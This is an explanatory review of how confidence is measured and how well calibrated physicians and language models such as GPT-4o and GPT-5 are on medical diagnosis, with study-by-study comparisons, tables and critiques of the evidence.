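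Open-ended diagnoses are harder to score because they usually consist of several tokens. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", written as five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the remaining tokens were then almost certain to follow, so the average was 0.754, which looks fairly confident. Averaging also favours long names. If the first token has a probability of 10% and the others nearly 100%, a five-token diagnosis averages about 82% and a two-token diagnosis about 55%.

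Multiplying the probabilities would give 10% for both, but this gives too low a figure for diseases with more than one name. For example, a model might give "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" 45% each, so the figure for either phrase would be half the 90% it gives the disease itself.

A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and this depends on what people write about as well as on how common diseases are. The probability it gives the next word is therefore not the probability of a disease. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* tested whether the two probabilities match. The researchers turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. They treated the token probability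 of "yes" as the probability of disease.

These probabilities were no higher for patients who had the disease than for those who didn't, with an average AUROC of 0.50. They always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, which is fairly close to the share of patients who had sepsis (43%) but about three times the share who had heart failure (11%). Asking the models to state a percentage worked no better, with an average AUROC of 0.51.

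Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the answer token is almost certain to be B, even if a second attempt would have led to C. Bentegeac and colleagues expect confidence to be harder to estimate for these models, because the decision involves many steps instead of one token.

### Sample consistency

To measure sample consistency, researchers ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 12 of 20 runs produce "pneumonia", its confidence in that diagnosis is 60%. This method also works without access to the model's internals, but the result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its measured confidence would be close to 100% on every question.

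The share of runs that give the most common answer ignores how the other runs are distributed. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* therefore also used a score based on entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are:

score = 1 − H ÷ log₂ k, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs giving each answer and k is the number of options. With five options, if 12 runs give A and 8 give B, the score is 0.58. If 12 give A and the remaining 8 are split evenly among the other four options, the score is 0.24, although the most common answer has a 60% share in both cases. With open-ended questions, researchers also have to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same disease, and they often use another language model to do this.

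The main drawback of running a model repeatedly is the time and tokens it takes. In the ultrasound study, one run of GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and used about 6,300 tokens per case. Twenty runs took 29 minutes and used about 128,000 tokens. About ten runs were enough for stable results. Running them at the same time would reduce the wait but not the number of tokens.

A model can also be consistently wrong, since sample consistency only measures whether it agrees with itself. Asking one model 20 times is more like asking one doctor 20 times than like asking 20 doctors. Repetition exposes random slips, but a model that has learned something false may repeat the mistake in every run. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only known symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia should all come up, but a model that has learned to favour common diagnoses may answer "flu"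 nearly every time. In the ultrasound study, GPT-4o's answers agreed closely from run to run, but its most common answer was correct in only 47% of cases. Its consistency was barely higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Estimators trained on internal activity

When a language model processes a case, it converts the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers can record these lists for past cases with known outcomes and train a small separate program to predict from these numbers whether the patient had a disease or whether the model's answer was right.

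The *Position Paper* did this for the presence of disease, using 4,096 numbers per patient from Mistral and 8,192 from Llama. The trained program consistently beat both token probability and stated confidence. For sepsis, it nearly matched a similar program trained directly on the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. That program did better overall, so the language model added cost without improving the predictions.

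| Method | Needs access to internals? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | A few words or a second request |
| Token probability | Yes, word probabilities | Almost none |
| Sample consistency | No | About 10 to 20 full runs |
| Trained estimator | Yes, internal activity | Past cases with known outcomes, and training |

### Which method works best?

Early results for token probability depended heavily on the model. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% to a group of its answers to US medical licensing questions, and 93% of those answers were right. Of the answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability, only 55% were right.

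In 2024, researchers compared stated confidence, token probability and sample consistency on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used about 700 open-ended questions from licensing exams, published case reports and scenarios written for the study, and physicians marked the answers. Sample consistency over 15 runs was generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones. For diagnosis, its best AUROC ranged from 0.68 for Llama 3 to 0.79 for GPT-4. Exceptions included Llama 3, for which stated confidence did better on diagnosis. Measuring consistency by how similar the answers were in meaning gave the best discrimination but poor calibration, because nearly all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave slightly worse discrimination and better calibration.

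Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 US licensing questions. Token probability predicted correct answers better in every model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. The advantage was mainly in discrimination, and GPT-4o's Brier scores differed little (0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence). These results don't contradict the 2024 comparison, because the study did not test sample consistency and used only questions with single-letter answers, the easiest case for token probability.

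Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 and found no overall winner. Sixteen of the methods need access to the model's internals. Stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses in two sets of doctor-patient conversations, but it did poorly on cases adapted from licensing exams, where sample consistency was best. The researchers argue that confidence should also depend on how much is known about the patient. In their method, MedConf, the model looks up the typical symptoms of its proposed diagnosis, checks which ones the patient has, lacks or hasn't mentioned, and then states a figure. On one set of conversations, MedConf's AUROC with Llama 3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 methods, but that average is easy to beat because it includes many weak methods.

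The ultrasound study, published in June 2026, tested three reasoning models and the older GPT-4o on 94 multiple-choice cases with images. Besides stated confidence and sample consistency, it used a combined score, the share of runs giving an answer multiplied by the average confidence stated for it. For example, an answer given in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scores 48%. The AUROC values were:

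| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Share of most common answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the margin of error, about 0.1 for each value. Sample consistency was clearly better than stated confidence only for Gemini 3 Pro. The combined score did best for three of the four models, but the researchers devised it using the same cases, so it needs testing on new ones. They did not test token probability.

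### How training changes a model's confidence

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards accurate probabilities. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a sentence continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30%. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.76, while one that gives them 70% and 30% averages 0.61. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of argument to explain why models tend to be well calibrated after the first stage.

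Later training can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and less closely afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

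A likely reason is that later training rewards the best answer instead of accurate probabilities. Suppose 70% of patients who fit a certain description have pneumonia. A model that reproduced this distribution would answer "pneumonia" 70% of the time. But a model rewarded for the best answer should say "pneumonia" every time. Its token probability and sample consistency would both approach 100%, although its chance of being right would still be 70%.

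Right-or-wrong grading also encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest, for example, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure and deducting nine points for each mistake. A model that was 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not train a model this way to test it.

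This kind of grading doesn't correct stated confidence either, because "B, 100% sure" and "B, 60% sure" earn the same mark if only the answer counts. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small open reasoning models mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidence figures were below 50%, and the figures were concentrated at a few high values even for wrong answers. This persisted when they trained one of the models with rewards for good calibration, because reinforcement learning only adjusts what a model produces. A model that almost never states 30% confidence gets few chances to learn when 30% would be right.

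## Are physicians overconfident in their diagnoses?

In the two studies with the most cases per doctor, physicians were overconfident by about 5 to 9 percentage points on average. Other researchers have reported gaps of 40 points or more, but only for cases that most of the doctors got wrong. Two studies seem to show underconfidence, though neither asked doctors for a probability.

### Easy and hard cases

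In 2013, researchers published an online experiment in which 118 general internists (specialists in adult medicine) from across the United States each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, roughly as they would in a hospital: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and finally the test that settled the diagnosis. After each stage, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

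The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If these ratings mean 72% and 64%, the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. Converting ratings to percentages makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it can't explain why confidence fell so little between the two sets of cases.

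Before the final test results arrived, the doctors also listed any further help they wanted. The more confident doctors asked for fewer diagnostic tests. On the harder cases, the doctors asked for more reference material but, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*, not for more second opinions or referrals. They may have sensed that these cases were unusual without suspecting that their diagnoses were wrong.

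The 58-point gap comes from only two vignettes. If both closely resembled a more common disease, nearly every competent doctor would have chosen it and had good reason to feel confident. Two other hard cases might have produced a much smaller gap.

### Doctors who doubted correct diagnoses

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct*, tested 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centres. Each participant read nine difficult cases, from a pool of 36, and listed possible diagnoses. Friedman explained in *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) that the case descriptions were two to four pages long but often left out the biopsy or scan that would have revealed the diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if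 the true disease appeared anywhere on the list.

Participants didn't give a percentage. They rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to seek help with the case, and the researchers treated a doctor who wouldn't seek help as sure of her diagnosis. The published percentages imply roughly these results:

| Group | Right | Felt sure | Sure but wrong | Unsure but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 50% | 40% | 13% | 23% |
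| Residents | 44% | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| Students | 26% | 15% | 5.5% | 16.5% |

All three groups doubted correct diagnoses more often than they trusted wrong ones. Lakhlifi and colleagues nevertheless list this work, in their survey on medical statistics, among the studies that showed clinicians to be overconfident. That description has some basis, since about a third of the diagnoses that faculty felt sure of were wrong.

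The study's design made underconfidence more likely to appear. A careful internist may want a colleague's opinion on a diagnosis she thinks is 80% likely to be right, and the researchers would have counted her as unsure. They also counted an answer as correct when the true disease was third on the physician's list, although a physician who ranked it third had good reason to be unsure.

A more recent survey has a similar problem. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* tested 206 anaesthesiology residents on 13 questions about how to establish that a patient is brain-dead. The residents answered 80.9% of the questions correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident, and the paper calls this 16.7-point difference underconfidence. Answers marked as confident were right 90.8% of the time, and the rest 63.3% of the time.

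Perfectly calibrated residents could have produced these figures. If they were 91% sure of some answers and 63% sure of the others, and marked only the first group as confident, their average confidence would be 81%, the same as their accuracy. Friedman and colleagues' results allow the same explanation. When doctors report only whether they feel sure, researchers can measure how often they are confidently wrong, but can't tell whether they are overconfident or underconfident on average.

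### Sixty headache patients

The headache study by Lakhlifi and colleagues provides better evidence, because the physicians judged many cases and rated their confidence on a scale designed to match accuracy. The participants were 19 general practitioners, 18 emergency physicians and 15 neurologists in France. The invitation described a study of triage decisions and did not mention confidence. The physicians read 60 vignettes of patients with a new headache and decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours or could safely wait for days or weeks. Half of the vignettes contained at least one "red flag", such as a fever, a stiff neck or a sudden onset, which made the case urgent under official guidelines.

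The 52 physicians averaged 87.5% confidence and 78.6% accuracy, a gap of 8.9 points. Individual gaps ranged from −8.4 to +24.8 points. Forty-six physicians were overconfident and six were underconfident.

| Case | Decision | Average number out of 60 | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent (right) | 21.6 | 89.0% |
| Urgent | Can wait (wrong) | 8.4 | 84.2% |
| Not urgent | Can wait (right) | 25.5 | 87.7% |
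| Not urgent | Urgent (wrong) | 4.5 | 81.7% |

Most of the overconfidence came from urgent cases. The physicians judged 72% of those correctly, but their average confidence was about 88%, a gap of 16 points. On the non-urgent cases, they were 85% accurate and about 87% confident, a gap of two points.

Median accuracy was 57.7% on vignettes with a single red flag, compared with 87.5% on those with two or more and 86.5% on those with none. As in the 2013 experiment, doctors were nearly as confident about the hardest cases as about the rest, and their confidence did not differ significantly among the three groups.

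A physician's confidence was typically only about four points higher when she was right than when she was wrong. If every physician lowered her confidence by nine points, average confidence would match average accuracy, but physicians would still average about 74% confidence in their wrong decisions and 79% in their right ones. The more overconfident physicians tended to be worse at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones (correlation −0.45).

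Lakhlifi and colleagues also report that the physicians underestimated their total score when they guessed it at the end of the test, but the figures in their preprint contradict each other. The median guess was 83.3%, above the average score of 78.6%, yet the reported median difference between guess and score was −10 points. The lower quartile of the guesses was also 83.3%, so at least three-quarters of the physicians guessed 83.3% or more. Nobody scored above 88.3%, so none of those physicians can have underestimated their score by more than five points, and the median difference cannot be −10. Their claim is therefore unreliable unless the researchers can correct the figures.

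### Reading X-rays and photographs

A study in *Radiology* by researchers from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel found a much larger gap. The news site ynet reported it in August (גואטה, 2026, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, "80% confidence, only 37% success"). In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or normal bone. On the hard X-rays, they were right about 37% of the time but about 80% confident.

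Participants were less accurate on the hard X-rays than if they had guessed between the two possible answers, which would have given 50% accuracy. These images must therefore have misled most of them, for example because a tumour looked like healthy bone. A clinician who had no idea and said "50%" would still have looked 13 points overconfident on these images. The participants' 43-point gap between confidence and accuracy shows that they failed to notice when an image was misleading, but it can't be taken as the average gap for clinicians who read X-rays.

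*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) used cases with a wider range of difficulty. The researchers showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to 67 medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 33%, a guess, to 100%. They then chose whether to do nothing, order tests, consult a colleague or start treatment. Biopsies supported the reference diagnoses, so the right answers were less in doubt than in the headache study.

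The dermatologists were overconfident by 6.3 points on average, the residents by 5.5 and the students by 14.8. The dermatologists' confidence also better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. When a dermatologist gave different confidence ratings to a right answer and a wrong answer, the right answer had the higher rating about 68% of the time. The figure was about 62% for residents and 54% for students, so the students' ratings did little better than chance.

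Slower answers were also more likely to be wrong. Dermatologists got 80% of their quickest answers right but only 50% of their slowest. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 113 internal medicine residents likewise reached correct diagnoses faster than wrong ones. They were also more confident in their correct diagnoses, by 0.89 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a large difference.

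### How much depends on the choice of cases

The headache study contained equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent cases, and the researchers didn't tell the physicians this. Most general practitioners see far fewer emergencies. If only one headache patient in 20 had been urgent, and the physicians had judged each kind of case as they did in the study, their overall accuracy would have risen to 84% and the average gap between their confidence and accuracy would have shrunk from about nine points to between two and three.

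That small average would combine two larger errors in opposite directions. When the physicians decided that a patient could wait, they would be about 88% confident and right 98% of the time. When they decided that a patient was urgent, they would be about 83% confident but right only 20% of the time. They would still miss 28% of emergencies. This is only an illustration, since real doctors would probably adjust to the rarity of emergencies, but it shows that the gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the mix of patients.

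The choice of cases matters even more when there are few of them, because a small set is more likely to consist mainly of misleading cases. The largest gap, 58 points, came from two vignettes, while the sets of 50 and 60 cases gave single-digit gaps for qualified doctors. The tasks were too different for this comparison to prove much.

Statistical artefacts explain the headache result less convincingly because the physicians were too accurate for the hard-easy effect to make them look overconfident. Artefacts could account for part of the gap in dermatology, where the task was harder and random errors couldn't push reported confidence below 33%.

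Lakhlifi and colleagues acknowledge that their physicians got no feedback during the test, so they couldn't notice and correct their overconfidence. Many doctors get little feedback at work either, but the test was less realistic in other ways. The physicians spent a median of 57 minutes on 60 patients, about a minute each, and couldn't ask a patient further questions. Helm and colleagues left out the patient's age, medical history and dermoscopic images (magnified views of the skin), all of which dermatologists would normally have. Doctors who have less information than usual may keep the level of confidence that suits their normal work.

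Asking doctors to rate their confidence can also affect their diagnoses. They may reconsider a weak answer, or the rating may distract them from the case. Researchers could check this by asking only half of the doctors for ratings and comparing the two groups' accuracy.

### Evidence from real patients

Some evidence suggests that doctors do better with real patients. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* recorded how residents reached a diagnosis in 55 medical cases. In 87% of them, the resident had suspected the final diagnosis at the start. The residents rated two-thirds of these diagnoses "practically certain", the highest point on the scale. A senior physician's diagnosis matched the resident's in 51 of the 55 cases (93%).

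These residents were very confident, but the high rate of agreement suggests that their confidence was mostly justified. The evidence is limited because the senior physician could have made the same mistake as the resident, and many of the patients may have had conditions that were easy to diagnose once the test results came back.

Autopsies can reveal errors that both doctors missed, but they cover only patients who died. If doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when the cause of death is unclear, the results will make them look less accurate than they are with other patients. Following up patients after they leave an emergency department can make doctors look more accurate than they are, because the hospital may never learn of some of its errors.

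Hospitals can reduce these problems by recording doctors' predictions for every patient and checking them later. *Confidence Calibration* (Amini, 2024) describes such a system for MRI scans of patients who had had surgery for soft tissue sarcoma, a type of cancer. Nine radiologists agreed to report the chance that the cancer had come back as "low" (up to 15%), "intermediate" (15% to 85%) or "high" (more than 85%). After 16 months, the reports were ready for review. If the cancer had returned in 30% of the patients in the "low" group, the radiologists would know that they were underestimating the risk. But the intermediate category is too wide to reveal much. A radiologist who used it for every patient would look well calibrated whether the cancer had returned in 20% of them or 80%.

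### Experience and specialty

Experience improves accuracy more reliably than it improves calibration. In Friedman and colleagues' study, faculty were right more often than residents, but their confidence matched the outcome about equally often, in 64% of cases for faculty and 63% for residents. The figure for students was 78%, but students were usually wrong and knew it, which makes a match by chance more likely. Students still did slightly better on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and ranges from 0 for a match no better than chance to 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.35 for students, 0.29 for faculty and 0.23 for residents.

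The dermatology students did worst by every measure. Their task may explain the difference, since they had to pick one of three diagnoses from a photograph, and a choice can seem obvious to someone who doesn't know what else to look for. Friedman and colleagues' students had to produce their own diagnoses for long, difficult cases, which probably made them more aware of what they didn't know. Fully qualified doctors had no clear advantage over residents in average calibration in either study.

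*Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review of research for radiologists, concludes that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence, especially among less competent people. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, as in the headache study, because when two doctors are equally confident, the less accurate one is more overconfident.

Years of practice don't always improve accuracy. *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* found that rheumatologists' top diagnosis was correct in only 32% of vignettes. Rheumatologists with more experience were no more likely to have the correct diagnosis among their top three.

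In the headache study, seniority, specialty and gender had no detectable effect on physicians' confidence in individual decisions. With 15 to 19 physicians in each specialty, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The specialties did differ in how readily they called a case urgent. Of the 30 urgent cases, neurologists missed 4.3 on average, emergency physicians 9.5 and general practitioners 10.6. Neurologists also raised the most false alarms, 6.8 compared with 4.3 for emergency physicians and 2.8 for general practitioners. Lakhlifi and colleagues suggest that neurologists are more cautious because they see more patients with serious causes of headache.

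Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, argue that the youngest and oldest doctors are the most prone to misplaced confidence. They asked 278 physicians how likely each of 50 general-knowledge statements was to be true, such as that the Euphrates runs through Baghdad. They then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well the probabilities matched the facts. The average score was 59.1 for physicians aged 34 or under, 63.0 for those aged 52 to 59, and 59.6 for those aged 60 or over. These differences are small compared with the spread of about 11 points within each age group, and only 21% of the doctors invited took part.

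The results also don't support the paper's emphasis on overconfidence. The physicians overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. They might, for example, give 80% to statements that were true 90% of the time and 20% to statements that were true 10% of the time. Both estimates would be too close to 50%, which is underconfidence. General-knowledge questions are in any case a poor guide to how doctors judge their own diagnoses.

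### Does overconfidence cause diagnostic errors?

Berner and Graber (2008), in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine*, accept that most diagnoses are correct but argue that physicians generally underestimate how likely they are to be wrong. They attribute this to the way physicians think and to a health system that reinforces the tendency. The journal supplement edited by Graber and Berner (2008), *Diagnostic Error: Is Overconfidence the Problem?*, had a more cautious subtitle and emphasised the need for systematic feedback.

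An article from the University of Oxford describes how overconfidence could lead to errors. An experienced doctor may trust her intuition so much that she stops analysing cases carefully. She then looks for evidence that supports her first diagnosis and rejects evidence that doesn't. This is plausible, but finding overconfident doctors who make mistakes wouldn't be enough to show that it happens.

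Most studies measure doctors' confidence after they have chosen a diagnosis, so confidence in that diagnosis can't have caused the original mistake, although it may stop them from correcting it. A misleading case can also cause both the error and the high confidence. If a tumour looks like normal bone on an X-ray, a radiologist may confidently miss it, and telling her to be less confident wouldn't make the tumour visible.

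Comparing doctors with each other doesn't solve the problem, because the same arithmetic builds a correlation between overconfidence and errors into the measure.

The evidence that confidence affects what doctors do next is stronger. In the 2013 experiment, more confident internists asked for fewer tests. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites research showing that dermatologists change their minds less often about whether a lesion is malignant when they are more confident. Helm and colleagues found that confidence was related to the decision to act or do nothing, most strongly among board-certified dermatologists and not significantly among students. They also cite a study in which pathologists whose confidence better distinguished their right diagnoses from their wrong ones were more likely to seek a second opinion when they were wrong.

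Even so, a wrong diagnosis often led to some action. Ten of the photographs in Helm and colleagues' study showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants recognised it 62.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 69.2%. In 12.1% of all answers about these photographs, they chose another diagnosis and recommended doing nothing, so about a third of the wrong answers would have left the patient without further care. In the other two-thirds, they chose to order tests, consult a colleague or start treatment, and a biopsy or a second opinion could have revealed the cancer.

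Too little confidence can also do harm. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that a doctor who seeks unnecessary advice may be talked out of a correct diagnosis. He worried more about doctors who are wrong but confident, because they may not look for more information and may resist it if offered.

None of these studies changed doctors' confidence to see whether their diagnoses improved. A direct test would randomly assign some doctors to receive a message that lowered their confidence without giving them information about the patient. All the doctors could then order tests or consult colleagues before making a final diagnosis. If those who received the message made fewer errors than the others, overconfidence would be a cause of error. The researchers would also have to count the extra tests doctors ordered and the correct diagnoses they abandoned.

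## Are language models overconfident or underconfident on medical questions?

Most language models tested on medical questions were overconfident, some by more than 30 percentage points. A few were underconfident, and GPT-5's stated confidence came close to its accuracy on exam questions. The direction of the error depends heavily on how hard the questions are and probably also on how researchers ask for a confidence figure, so the same model can look overconfident in one study and underconfident in another.

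### Models up to GPT-4o

It is only partly true that models up to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, though research on them left that impression. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing examinations in internal medicine, general surgery, paediatrics, psychiatry, and obstetrics and gynaecology. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965. For every question, the model had to divide 100% among the four options.

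The models' confidence averaged 76.1% when their answers were right and 74.4% when they were wrong, so it was almost useless for finding mistakes. GPT-4o did better than most, averaging 64% when right and 59% when wrong, but a doctor who saw a figure of about 60% still couldn't have told whether the answer was right.

Poor discrimination doesn't imply overconfidence, though, and the calibration gaps varied widely:

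| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.9% | +18.7 |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 50.6% | 84.3% | +33.7 |
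| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 |

Seven models were overconfident by 18 to 34 points. Four, including three of the most accurate, were underconfident by 3 to 11 points, and one had almost no gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

In Omar's study of 12 models, the less accurate models tended to be more confident (correlation −0.40). This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't mean that a particular model's most confident answers are its worst. Most of the 12 were slightly more confident when they were right. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) also found that higher confidence went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.50 for English questions and −0.56 for Arabic ones.

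GPT-4o's underconfidence may come from the way Omar asked for the figures. Omar had the model divide 100% among the answer options, so anything it gave to the other options left less for its own answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also gave GPT-4o their 500 Indian exam questions with the original options, and asked for a single confidence figure. It got 78% right with an average confidence of 91%, so it was overconfident by 12.5 points. In Omar's study it was underconfident by 11 points, with 74% right and an average confidence of 63%. The cause remains uncertain because the studies used different questions and neither tried both ways of asking on the same questions.

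### GPT-5 on exam questions

In an August 2026 paper, Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested four other models on the same 500 questions. The last column shows the share of each model's answers that were wrong and given with more than 80% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap (points) | Wrong and over 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | −1.9 | 3.4% |
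| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | +12.5 | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | +15.8 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | +19.5 | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | +48.9 | 49.8% |

Mistral 7B was right half the time but was almost always certain of its answers. GPT-5 was the only one of the five models whose confidence was lower than its accuracy, which the paper describes as consistent underconfidence.

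That description is too strong for a gap of 1.9 points. With 500 questions, chance can move the gap by about three points in either direction. The researchers repeated the test three times with different warnings in the prompt, and GPT-5's gaps were −1.8, −1.3 and −3.8 points. Only the last is larger than the margin of error, and the four tests aren't independent evidence because they all used the same questions. GPT-5 was close to well calibrated on these questions, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.065, when even a perfectly calibrated model would score roughly 0.02 to 0.03 by chance.

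GPT-5 also made far fewer confident mistakes. About a fifth of its wrong answers came with more than 80% confidence, compared with five-sixths of GPT-4o's. Some of this difference arises because GPT-5 was less confident overall. Its confidence averaged about 81%, so many of its correct answers must also have had 80% confidence or less. The paper doesn't report AUROC or any other measure of discrimination.

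In November 2026, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* reported that two open models were strongly overconfident on multiple-choice questions in both languages, so the GPT-5 findings don't represent all recent work.

### Underconfidence on cases that models almost always get right

Much larger negative gaps appeared in another paper from August 2026, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. The task was to decide whether an invented patient's memory problems came from Alzheimer-type decline or from depression. The 45 vignettes were each presented with three different prompts, making 135 trials, 27 of which had evenly balanced evidence and no right answer.

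The main results come from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. It was right in 93.5% of the other 108 trials, but its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. GPT-5.5, tested for comparison, was right in all 108 with an average confidence of 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points.

GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so the gap had to be negative unless the model reported 100% confidence for every patient. The size of the gap is still informative, since 79% is well below 100%. But the cases were so easy for GPT-5.5 that they can't show whether its confidence would fall far enough on cases it got wrong.

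The way the paper defines a right answer makes the gap harder to interpret. The vignettes came from a list of clinical features, each weighted towards one of two diagnoses, and the diagnosis with the greater total weight counted as correct. A patient with moderately Alzheimer-like features therefore had Alzheimer-type decline by definition. Some real patients with the same features would turn out to have depression. If one in five did, 80% would be the right confidence, but a model that said 80% would look 20 points underconfident in this test.

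Harder questions can provide better evidence of underconfidence, because lower accuracy leaves more room for overconfidence. On Omar's questions, GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points while getting about a quarter wrong, and Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 6 points while getting more than a third wrong. Neither result can be a ceiling effect, although both may be due to the instruction to divide 100% among four options.

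The hard-easy effect may also contribute to the gaps, since models' confidence often changes less than their accuracy does. GPT-5 averaged 81% confidence and 83% accuracy on the exam questions, while GPT-5.5 averaged 79% confidence and 100% accuracy on the vignettes.

### Overconfidence on ambiguous cases

GPT-4.1 nano's average of −15 points includes the nine trials mentioned in the first section, in which moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. The model was right in four of them and overconfident by 28 points. Its confidence averaged 76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong.

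These nine trials came from only three vignettes, each shown with three prompts. Even if the model's true accuracy on such patients were 72.8%, it would get four or fewer of them right about one time in 15. The paper also picked out this group because it had the worst result of the 12 groups with a right answer. The finding is a good reason to test the model on more patients of this kind, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how overconfident the model is about them.

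GPT-4.1 nano also appeared overconfident in the 27 trials with evenly balanced evidence. When two diagnoses are equally likely, the right confidence in either is 50%, but the model's average was 68%. This comparison assumes that the evidence was as balanced as the paper intended.

An average can hide errors like these when most cases are easy. Suppose that half of a memory clinic's patients resembled the clearest cases, on which the model was 85% confident and always right, and the other half resembled the nine ambiguous trials. The model's average confidence would be 79% and its accuracy 72%, so it would be overconfident by 7 points overall, although it was underconfident by 15 points on the clearest cases.

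### Missing and conflicting information

The same paper compared vignettes with clear evidence, vignettes with conflicting findings, and vignettes that left out something important, such as memory test results or a relative's account. For the trials that had a right answer, GPT-4.1 nano's results were:

| Information | Right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36 of 36 | 84% |
| Conflicting | 31 of 36 | 78% |
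| Missing | 34 of 36 | 73% |

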